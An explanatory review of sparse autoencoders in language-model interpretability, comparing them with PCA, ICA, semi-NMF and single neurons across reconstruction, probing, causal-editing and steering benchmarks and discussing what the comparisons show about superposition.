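# Sparse autoencoders compared with rival decompositions: what the comparisons show about how models represent information

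## What sparse autoencoders claim and why the claims need controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a long learned list. Many of the parts have a readable meaning. For example, one responds to legal terms and another to DNA sequences. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It spread after two groups applied it to small language models in 2023, and researchers have since trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

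Many researchers also cite SAE results as evidence that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. SAEs are built on this assumption, so their output alone cannot test it. A test also needs controls, such as other methods or deliberately random conditions run on the same network, to show what score is reachable without the claimed property.

### Activations, features and superposition

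A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the comparisons, has 26 layers, and its activations have 2,304 numbers each. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Others work on the neurons inside a layer, whose values pass through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

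A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or that the token is a surname. In the standard account, each feature has its own direction in activation space and a strength along that direction. In the best-known illustration, which uses vectors for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built much of the current theory on this account in *Toy Models of Superposition*, though they found "feature" hard to define and used several working definitions.

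Interpretation would be easy if each neuron stood for one feature. Often it does not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual word for such a neuron is polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis an activation x with n numbers has the form

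x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, the a's are their strengths, and m is much larger than n. Since n dimensions have room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, some of the f's must overlap, and a strong feature then looks like a faint trace of its neighbors. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It costs little as long as the features are sparse, meaning that nearly all the a's are zero on any one token.

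*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case: two features in one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². Then h is zero, and the decoder reports neither. The decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 0.99 when features are present 1% of the time and 0.57 when they are present 30% of the time. A purely linear decoder recovers 0.5 however rare the features are. Storing two features in one number therefore works only when the features are rare and the decoder is nonlinear.

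Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions. They thought it very unclear how far this applies to real networks.

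Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features lie along two neuron axes and are then rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and the network represents no more features than before. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, in which a network has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

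### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE handles one activation at a time. First comes the encoder, which computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a pattern to look for. For each one, the encoder measures how well x matches the pattern, adds an offset from b_enc, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The results form the sparse code z, a list of m numbers, mostly zeros. Each position in the list is a latent, and the average number of nonzero latents per token is the L0.

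The decoder then turns the code back into an activation:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec.

Here each latent has a fixed direction d, and the decoder sums these directions, weighting each by its latent's value in the code. The formula has the same form as the superposition hypothesis, with the learned d's replacing the unknown f's. The set of all d's is called the dictionary, which is overcomplete when m exceeds n.

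Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity small, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the code, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. At λ = 0, nothing pushes an overcomplete SAE toward sparsity, and it can copy its input using any number of latents. As λ rises, fewer latents fire and the copy gets worse. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also fixed the length of the directions, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the code sparser, by making the d's longer and the z's smaller. Later designs often drop the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps a set number of the largest latents on each token and zeroes the others; a BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number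 over a batch; a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for every latent.

Stronger algorithms exist for the same mathematical problem, but Bricken and colleagues chose not to use them, partly because a powerful solver might find features that the network cannot read. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a network cannot be doing it. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer and should be about as powerful as one. Shi and colleagues note that this argument has not yet been tested empirically.

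The researcher also chooses the width m. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, using eight billion activations. The number of latents is therefore not a count of the network's features. Gemma Scope, the paper introducing a large public collection of SAEs, points out that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

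### Why the output is not evidence by itself

SAE training optimizes for a sparse sum over an overcomplete set of directions whatever vectors go in, because the loss rewards sparsity and the chosen width sets the number of directions. Similarly, a least-squares line fit returns a straight line even when the points follow a curve. If the network stores a quantity along a curve, or in a dense form that involves every dimension at once, the SAE still produces latents, and many of them may be easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, obtained describable latents even from networks with random weights. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

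How well an SAE fits can vary, as can how much better it fits than a rival that lacks some ingredient of the SAE. Such comparisons are informative only if we know which claim they are supposed to test.

A usefulness claim holds that a decomposition helps with a task such as detecting harmful requests or steering a model's output. A recovery claim holds that the learned directions are the ones the network uses. A superposition claim holds that the network uses more such directions than it has dimensions. Showing that the network uses more of the learned directions than it has dimensions would provide most of the support needed for a superposition claim, but few other inferences from one claim to another are safe.

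*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAEs can reproduce much of the variance in activations without recovering most of the directions that generated them. The researchers made artificial activations by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 at a time, with some directions occurring far more often than others. They then trained SAEs of four designs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match how the data were made. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

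Superposition is certain here because the researchers built it in. The recovery claim fails for most directions, although 71% would seem respectable on a real network. Whether the SAEs are useful remains open. Almost all the directions they found were common ones, so they might work well for someone who wants to detect a common feature. Conversely, when an SAE is worse than a simple classifier at detecting a concept, that counts against its usefulness for that task, but the network may still represent the concept in superposition.

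Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the activation carries some information about it, and the highest is that an account in terms of features predicts behavior it was not fitted to. Their distinction between reading a feature's value and identifying its direction matters throughout the comparisons. A decoder may read the value accurately from the activation even though nobody has identified the direction, because different sets of directions can account for the same data.

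### The common scores

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always answering with the mean scores 0. The score weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ widely from how much the network depends on it. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE that spent 593 latents on the surroundings of one high-variance direction, though disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output. For this reason many papers add a behavioral measure, loss recovered. The experimenter puts x̂ in place of x inside the running model and checks how much of its ability to predict the next token survives, on a scale where 0 means no better than replacing x with zeros and 1 means no damage.

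Automated interpretability tests whether a latent's meaning can be put into words. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description. A second model, or a second call to the same one, then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in other passages. Cunningham and colleagues scored the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the highest score was for a latent described mainly as "the number 5". Korznikov and colleagues used a yes-or-no version with 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that do not, so guessing scores 0.5. Heap and colleagues mostly used "fuzzing", in which the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Scores from different versions therefore cannot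 be compared directly. In every version, the score measures how well the description matches the latent, not whether the network uses the latent's direction.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents track a concept that the researcher names in advance. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labeled examples, and sparse probing limits it to k latents, often just one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations run on more than 200 SAEs, picks the latents whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples. It then trains the probe on 4,000 texts and tests it on 1,000, for 35 yes-or-no tasks such as recognizing a profession, a language or a news topic. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the concept. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of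 latents, one may do so by chance.

Causal editing intervenes in the model rather than only observing it. The standard test is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, a method might identify certain latents as carrying a city's continent. To test this, the experimenter gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", replaces those latents at the word "Paris" with the values they take at "Tokyo" in another sentence, decodes the result back into the activation, and lets the model continue. It should now answer "Asia". The same edit on the prompt "People in Paris speak" should not change the answer "French". The Cause score is the share of successful changes, the Isolation score is the share of other attributes left intact, and the RAVEL score is their average.

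An edit that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Isolation if the model's original answers were correct, so its average is 0.5. A method that changes everything may also get a middling average, so readers need the separate Cause and Isolation scores to distinguish the two.

Some scores are also too noisy for the comparisons people make with them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests whether scores in the SAEBench suite are stable across random seeds, agree with known truth, and distinguish dictionaries as training proceeds. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the audit, re-evaluating the same dictionary with a new seed shifted the steadiest scores by about 0.2% and the least steady by 23%. If two SAEs are evaluated once each, their scores must differ by nearly four standard deviations of that noise for the difference to be reliable.

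### What makes a comparison fair

The methods have to be compared on activations from the same model, layer and text. When Huang and colleagues used their best method to edit the country of a city in Llama2-7B, the Isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. If they had tested a rival at layer 8 and compared it with their own method at layer 16, the rival would have looked much worse because of the layer alone.

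Decompositions also need to be compared at the same number of active parts, because almost any of them reconstructs better when it can use more. SAEBench includes principal component analysis, an older technique that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. With all its components it reconstructs the activations perfectly, but its L0 (the number of active components) is then about as large as the number of dimensions, so the perfect score doesn't show that it is better than an SAE that uses 50 latents. Karvonen and colleagues therefore train every SAE design at six sparsity levels, from 20 to 640 active latents, on the same data in the same order. They also note that sparsity can mislead. An infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, but nobody would learn anything from it because it would only be storing each activation as a separate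 entry.

Equal tuning is harder to check from outside, since authors tend to know their own method best. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Makelov and colleagues of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. SAEs trained on text from that task beat SAEs trained on general text in every causal test. But the general SAEs took more resources to train and were tuned over a narrower range of settings, so the results don't fully separate the effect of the training text from that of the tuning.

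Labels can enter a method at more than one point. In the RAVEL experiments on Llama2-7B, the SAE scored 48.6% on entities held out from training, and the best method scored 60.1%. The best method learned its directions from labeled examples of what each edit should do, whereas the SAE learned its directions without labels and relied on a classifier trained on labels only to choose which latents to edit. The 11.5-point gap therefore reflects differences in supervision as well as in decomposition. When Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench, they replaced the classifier with a mask trained on 7,000 labeled edits to optimize Cause and Isolation directly. An SAE's score under this procedure depends partly on the mask, so a difference between an SAE and a rival dictionary can be credited to their directions only if the rival also has a mask trained on the same examples.

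## Principal component analysis and independent component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are decades older than SAEs and take much less compute. Standard versions of both return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so they are a natural control for testing whether an SAE's results depend on an overcomplete dictionary. If the results do depend on one, PCA and ICA should do worse.

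### How the two methods choose directions

PCA subtracts the mean from every activation, then finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Next it finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on until it has n perpendicular directions, called the principal components. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the n-by-n table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. An activation's score on a component is its projection onto that direction, which can be positive or negative. No other fixed set of k directions reconstructs the activations with less squared error than the first k components. But PCA selects directions by variance alone, so it does not favor those that are active on few tokens.

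ICA assumes that each activation is a sum of independent sources, each with its own direction. A sum of many independent quantities tends toward a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. A projection that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than a projection that isolates one, and ICA searches for the least Gaussian projections. It does so in three steps:

1. Center the activations by subtracting their mean.
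2. Whiten them, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the variance is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Rotate the axes until the projections onto them are as far from Gaussian as possible.

After whitening, every rotation leaves the covariance unchanged, so a rotation can be chosen only by the shape of the distributions it produces. FastICA, the usual algorithm, commonly measures that shape by averaging log cosh(s) over all tokens, where s is the projection. This function behaves like s²/2 near zero and like |s| far from it, so a few extreme values do not dominate the average. For a Gaussian projection with variance 1, the average is about 0.375, and FastICA looks for the rotation whose projections have averages far from this value. A sparse projection with the same variance, equal to 10 on 0.5% of tokens, −10 on another 0.5%, and zero on the rest,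 has an average of about 0.093.

Excess kurtosis, another common measure of shape, is the average fourth power of the centered projection divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and 97 for the sparse projection above. High values mean that a projection is usually near its mean and occasionally very far from it.

ICA's axes are perpendicular in the whitened space but need not be in the original space. Unlike PCA, ICA can therefore find features at oblique angles to one another in the original space, as long as there are no more than n of them.

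### Two examples in the plane

Take again two features along perpendicular directions at an angle to the neuron axes, this time independent and sparse. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition. If the features have equal variance v, the covariance matrix is v times the identity, meaning that the variance is the same in every direction, and PCA has no reason to prefer one pair of axes to another. ICA does. If each feature has excess kurtosis κ, a projection at angle θ from the first has excess kurtosis

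κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which is κ along either feature and only κ/2 halfway between them. ICA finds both directions, up to their sign.

Now put three independent sparse features of equal variance v into the same plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The horizontal variance is v(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 1.5v, the vertical variance is v(¾ + ¾) = 1.5v, and the cross terms cancel. The covariance is therefore 1.5v times the identity, so PCA again cannot single out a direction. ICA can return only two directions for the three features, and they must be perpendicular because whitening only rescales the plane here. No two of the features are perpendicular, so ICA can recover at most one of them.

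Kurtosis is κ/2 in every direction, so it does not help choose a rotation. The log-cosh measure is sensitive to more than the fourth power and does vary with direction. If each feature is on for 1% of tokens at a fixed strength and off otherwise, the best rotation puts one component along a feature, say f₁, and the other along the vertical axis. The vertical component is positive when f₂ is on and negative when f₃ is on, but it is 30 degrees away from the line of each.

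An SAE with three latents can do better if its encoder computes ReLU(fₖ · x) for each feature. When only f₁ is on, at strength a, the three projections are a, −a/2 and −a/2. The ReLU sets the two negative projections to zero, so the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Errors occur only when two or more features are on together, which happens on about 0.03% of tokens.

### The baselines of 2023

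Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and the raw coordinates of the residual stream. They used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and SAEs with twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions. For each method, they scored 150 features using automated interpretability.

In the early layers, the SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives. ICA was the best of these, and by layer 4 it scored about as well as the SAE. In layer 5, the final layer, the SAE had almost no lead. The researchers thought that SAEs might work less well in late layers, but they also suspected that the scoring method might be at fault. Late features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the model's output, and the judge is not given that information.

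Because ICA converged slowly, the researchers ran it on only about four million residual-stream activations. They gave PCA the same amount of data as their SAEs, which generally trained on 5 to 50 million activations. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, trace the ICA baseline to an unoptimized scikit-learn routine and report that a naive FastICA run often fails to converge on language-model activations. A poor fit may therefore explain part of the early gap.

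Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether sparsity gave the SAE an unfair advantage. A principal component has a positive score on roughly half of all activations, while an SAE latent fires only above a threshold. They therefore tested versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the K strongest components on each token, with K set to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This change removed at most a small fraction of the SAE's lead.

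SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions had interpretability scores similar to those of overcomplete SAEs, although the smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. The SAEs' lead over PCA and ICA suggests that sparse training found more interpretable directions, but it is weak evidence for superposition, because the latents did not have to outnumber the dimensions to be interpretable.

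ICA plausibly did well among the baselines because it looks for features with heavy-tailed activations. Cunningham and colleagues argued that real features should stand out in this way, since interference from many other features should add up to roughly Gaussian noise. But the supporting correlation between kurtosis and interpretability was weak (0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table).

PCA also did worse than SAEs in a causal test on layer 11 of Pythia-410M, which again used name completion ("Alice gave a snack to"). The researchers changed a name in the sentence, recorded the activations, and copied selected latents or components from the changed sentence into the original run. They then measured how far the model's predictions remained from those for the changed sentence. Reaching a given distance took fewer replacements and smaller edits with SAE latents than with principal components.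 An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the penalty seems to matter. But SAEs with a stronger penalty reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they could not bring the predictions as close to those for the changed sentence. The researchers did not run this test with ICA.

### Principal components against newer SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA to much more data, 200 million activations of Gemma-2-2B, and treated all 2,304 components as latents. Their own SAEs had up to about 65,000 latents. The public Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above PCA in automated interpretability. The SAEs also did better in sparse probing, and their lead grew substantially when the probe used five latents instead of one.

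Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. Dictionary size is another possible explanation, since a probe that picks the best five entries from 65,000 has far more options than one choosing from 2,304. Noise also makes it hard to establish a small lead with one latent. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, two single-run scores on this test must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different with one latent, and by 0.012 with five.

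Reconstruction scores can make PCA look better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten models and found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In the most extreme model, a single component could therefore explain 99.9% of the variance while reproducing almost nothing else about the text. Massive activations inflate SAE scores too. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

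Delisle and Tan therefore also scored reconstruction on the variance outside that component. They used SAEs with four times as many latents as dimensions and allowed 64 active latents per token. These SAEs beat both the first 64 principal components and an adaptive version of PCA that also used 64 components, though the SAEs left 12 to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The adaptive version is the fairer comparison because it can use different components for different activations, much as an SAE can use different latents.

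PCA chooses its directions by variance alone. The SAE may outperform it because the SAE has more directions than dimensions, or because the SAE's directions suit sparse data better. ICA helps separate these explanations because it also seeks sparse-looking projections but cannot have more directions than dimensions.

### ICA on current models

Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations for each residual-stream layer. By comparison, each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They attributed FastICA's trouble converging on such activations to the large number of dimensions, some tokens with very large activations, and a few components that settle slowly or oscillate, and they made three changes so that it would converge.

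Liu and Han first divided every activation by its length, which reduces the influence of massive activations but discards each activation's magnitude. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has stopped changing between iterations, so a few unstable components can cause a whole layer to fail. Liu and Han relaxed this rule, accepting a layer once 95% of its components had stabilized and flagging the rest as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, so some layers ended up with fewer components than dimensions.

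The effect of the first two changes is clearest on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers:

| Activations | Layers accepted, usual rule | Layers accepted, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by length | 8 | 10 |

The ICA components had higher kurtosis than the SAE directions, and random directions were close to Gaussian. ICA searches for non-Gaussian projections, so the high kurtosis of its components mainly confirms that the optimizer worked. The SAE result is more informative because SAE directions scored well above random ones even though SAE training does not maximize kurtosis. The two methods therefore appear to pick up some of the same structure.

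To test whether people could interpret the ICA components, annotators examined 50 chosen at random from each model. They found a usable description for 142 of the 150 and were highly confident in 127. A second expert then wrote new sentences to test those 127 descriptions, and judged 121 supported and the other six partly supported. For example, one GPT-2 component responded to discussion of video games. It scored 16.4 at the word "by" in a sentence about a tank and its healers, and −0.3 at the same word in a matching sentence about a manager and a team. The audit shows that people can describe ICA components, but it does not show that ICA is better than other methods, because the annotators did not examine SAE latents, principal components or random directions under the same protocol.

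Kurtosis also affects how easy a component is to describe. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of preceding text a component needs before it responds. Components with higher kurtosis usually needed fewer (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models). Many of them respond to a single word or short phrase, which a judge can see immediately in the examples. A method that favors heavy tails may therefore score higher on interpretability partly because it finds simple, local patterns.

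#### Sparse probing

Liu and Han tested ICA with SAEBench's sparse-probing test, averaging over two layers per model. They split each ICA component into a positive half and a negative half because ICA scores are signed, and the probe could use either half. They did the same for PCA. They also tested public SAEs and ITDA, a method that builds a sparse dictionary with little training.

ICA was competitive with the public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. PCA had the same limit on the number of directions as ICA and the same split into halves, so its lower scores suggest that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to the tested concepts than variance.

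For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the comparison also included Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first part of the dictionary works as a smaller dictionary on its own. Liu and Han cut these SAEs down to their smaller dictionaries, which still scored below ICA. Reducing the dictionary size was therefore not enough for an SAE to match ICA.

#### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing a few components affects one concept without affecting others. The experimenter trains a probe for each of several news topics, finds the N components most closely tied to one topic, and sets them to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy of that topic's probe minus the average drop for the other probes.

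ICA beat the public SAEs when N, the number of components removed, was small or medium. At larger N, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better. This pattern partly reflects dictionary size. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA has at most 4,608 half-components, and removing 500 takes away more than a tenth of them. Removing 500 latents from an SAE with 16,384 takes away about 3%. At small N, the larger dictionary can put the SAE at a disadvantage, because a wide dictionary may split one concept among several latents, and removing a few then leaves much of the concept intact. The result deserves little weight, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found the measure unreliable.

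#### Overlap with SAE directions

ICA and an SAE could get similar scores because they find the same directions. To test this, Liu and Han took each ICA component and found the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions on the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most matches were moderate, but some were much closer and others much weaker. The median similarity stayed moderate across layers in all three models.

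Their examples come from the components that the annotators had examined. The table gives the lowest, median and highest similarity in each model's sample.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

If Gemma's SAE consisted of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given component would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. The weakest Gemma example is therefore no closer than chance, while the median example is far above chance. Still, a similarity of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees.

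An ICA component and an SAE latent can respond to the same text even when their directions differ. The median GPT-2 example is a component that responds to the word "after". On the text where it scored highest, its nearest SAE latent was the most active latent in the SAE. In all three of the lowest-similarity examples, however, the nearest latent was inactive. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE latents mostly peaked at single tokens, while several ICA components stayed active across related words such as "deposit", "check" and "cash".

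If two methods detect concepts about equally well with directions that are often 65 degrees apart, good detection cannot establish that either method has recovered the directions the network uses.

### What a tie with a larger dictionary implies

The sparse-probing results favor trying ICA first when the goal is only to detect fairly common concepts, since it needs much less data and no trained dictionary. The results also weaken one argument for superposition. If a method with at most n directions detects the tested concepts about as well as an SAE with many more, the SAE's score on those concepts cannot show that the network needs more than n directions.

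The network could have more than n features despite the tie. In the example with three features in a plane, ICA puts one component along f₁ and the other along the vertical axis. Liu and Han's method splits each component into a positive and a negative half. When only one feature is on, the positive half of the first component responds only to f₁, the positive half of the vertical component only to f₂, and its negative half only to f₃. A probe that uses one half-component can therefore detect each feature almost as well as a probe on a three-latent SAE. ICA would tie with the SAE on this test even though the plane holds three features in superposition and the vertical component points along none of them.

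Real benchmarks also cover few concepts. SAEBench's sparse-probing test has only 35. Even if a network stored tens of thousands of features in 2,304 dimensions, ICA could still have a component that tracks each of those 35 concepts well enough. It would fail on rarer features that the benchmark does not include.

The Matryoshka result is harder to interpret. The smaller dictionaries scored below ICA, so SAEs may need extra latents to match it. That could be because the network has more features than a small dictionary can hold, or because SAEs use their latents inefficiently, for example by representing one concept with several latents. Sparse probing does not distinguish between these explanations.

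Comparing reconstruction error at a fixed number of active parts would be more informative. In the three-feature plane, an SAE needs one latent whenever a single feature is on. ICA needs one component for f₁ but two each for f₂ and f₃, an average of 5/3. With two features on rotated perpendicular axes, both methods need only one. Superposition should therefore give ICA a larger error than an SAE at the same number of active parts, even where the two detect features equally well. Delisle and Tan made this comparison with PCA, but Liu and Han's benchmarks do not include it for ICA. A smaller error for the SAE would not by itself establish superposition, because a wide dictionary can also use fewer active parts by giving frequent combinations of features a separate latent.

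## Non-negative matrix factorization and individual neurons

A reconstruction from principal or independent components can add a component on one token and subtract it on another. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) only lets components add, as the ReLU does in an SAE. One variant of NMF groups neurons that fire together. Other researchers use single neurons instead of learned directions, which is the control that takes the least compute because it needs no training.

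### Parts that only add

Put the activations of a layer's neurons into a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. NMF looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z describes one part by listing how strongly each neuron belongs to it. Each row of Y gives the strength of one part on every token. In plain NMF, neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so every entry of ZY is a sum of terms that are zero or positive, and no part can cancel what another contributes.

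Plain NMF cannot produce negative entries, but neurons in current language models often have negative values. *Semi-NMF* therefore requires only Y to be non-negative. A part may raise some neurons and lower others, and two parts may have opposite effects on the same neuron, but a token cannot contain a negative amount of a part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that most work on neural networks uses this form because preprocessing the activations to suit plain NMF may distort them.

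Suppose five neurons have these values on four tokens:

| Neuron | "violin" | "concert" | "court" | "royalties" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Two parts reproduce the table exactly. The music part is (2, 2, 1, 0, 0), with strengths 1, 2, 0 and 1 on the four tokens. The law part is (0, 0, 1, 3, −1), with strengths 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each part is a group of neurons that change together, and "royalties" contains both. Neuron 3 belongs to both groups, so it looks polysemantic when viewed alone.

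Without the sign constraint, the "violin" and "royalties" columns would serve equally well as the two parts, because "court" equals "royalties" minus "violin". Semi-NMF excludes this solution but allows others. For example, subtracting a tenth of the law part from the music part gives a new part that also fits the table with no negative strengths. The new part involves all five neurons instead of three, so a preference for small groups would favor the original music part.

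A good fit is only weak evidence that the parts are real. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that r semi-NMF parts can reconstruct any matrix at least as well as the best r − 1 parts without a sign constraint. Their proof adds one part equal to minus the sum of the others, so that all the parts sum to zero. Raising every strength on a token by the same amount then leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the strengths can be raised until none is negative. The three feature directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, f₁, f₂ and f₃, also sum to zero. With these as its parts, semi-NMF can rebuild every point in the plane, even if the data are a round cloud with no features in it.

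### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They worked on the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block in each layer that contains the neurons. An MLP reads the residual stream, computes a value aᵢ for each neuron, and adds

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d

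back to the stream, where d is the number of neurons and vᵢ is the fixed output direction of neuron i. A part therefore has a direction in the residual stream too, namely the sum of its neurons' output directions, weighted by their entries in Z.

Shafran and colleagues trained the factorization on 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 concepts, and extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 parts per layer. At every training step they kept only the largest 1% of each part's entries (5% in GPT-2) and set the rest to zero, which leaves each part with about 92 of the 9,216 neurons in a Gemma-2-2B layer.

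The first experiment tested detection. GPT-4o-mini described each part from the tokens where that part was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the parts matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. Public SAEs did about as well, and SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences did worse.

#### The steering comparison

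Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes, to push the text toward a concept. The main comparison used 100 parts per layer in Llama and Gemma. For each part, the researchers tried seven strengths and both signs, and sampled eight continuations of "I think that" for each combination. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well they expressed the concept, using prompts from the steering benchmark AxBench. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low, and the researchers kept the best setting for each part.

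The baselines were 100 random latents from public SAEs, the small SAEs trained on the same sentences, and difference-in-means. Difference-in-means uses labels. It subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. The semi-NMF parts steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and they often matched or beat difference-in-means. Their scores were still low. In Llama, the averages ran from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2.

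The result shows that a decomposition can beat SAEs at steering with far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. It does not show how many features the models have, since 200 sentences on 20 concepts would exercise only a small share of them. The comparison with SAEs also has some weak points:

- Each method steered toward its own concepts. Parts drawn from 20 prepared concepts may be broader, and easier to express in a short text, than latents picked at random from a dictionary of many thousands.
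- The small SAEs were a poor match for the task. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and found training unstable with so little data.
- PCA and ICA were missing. The researchers left them out because earlier work had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests, but one of the two studies they cite, by Cunningham and colleagues, never ran its causal test with ICA.

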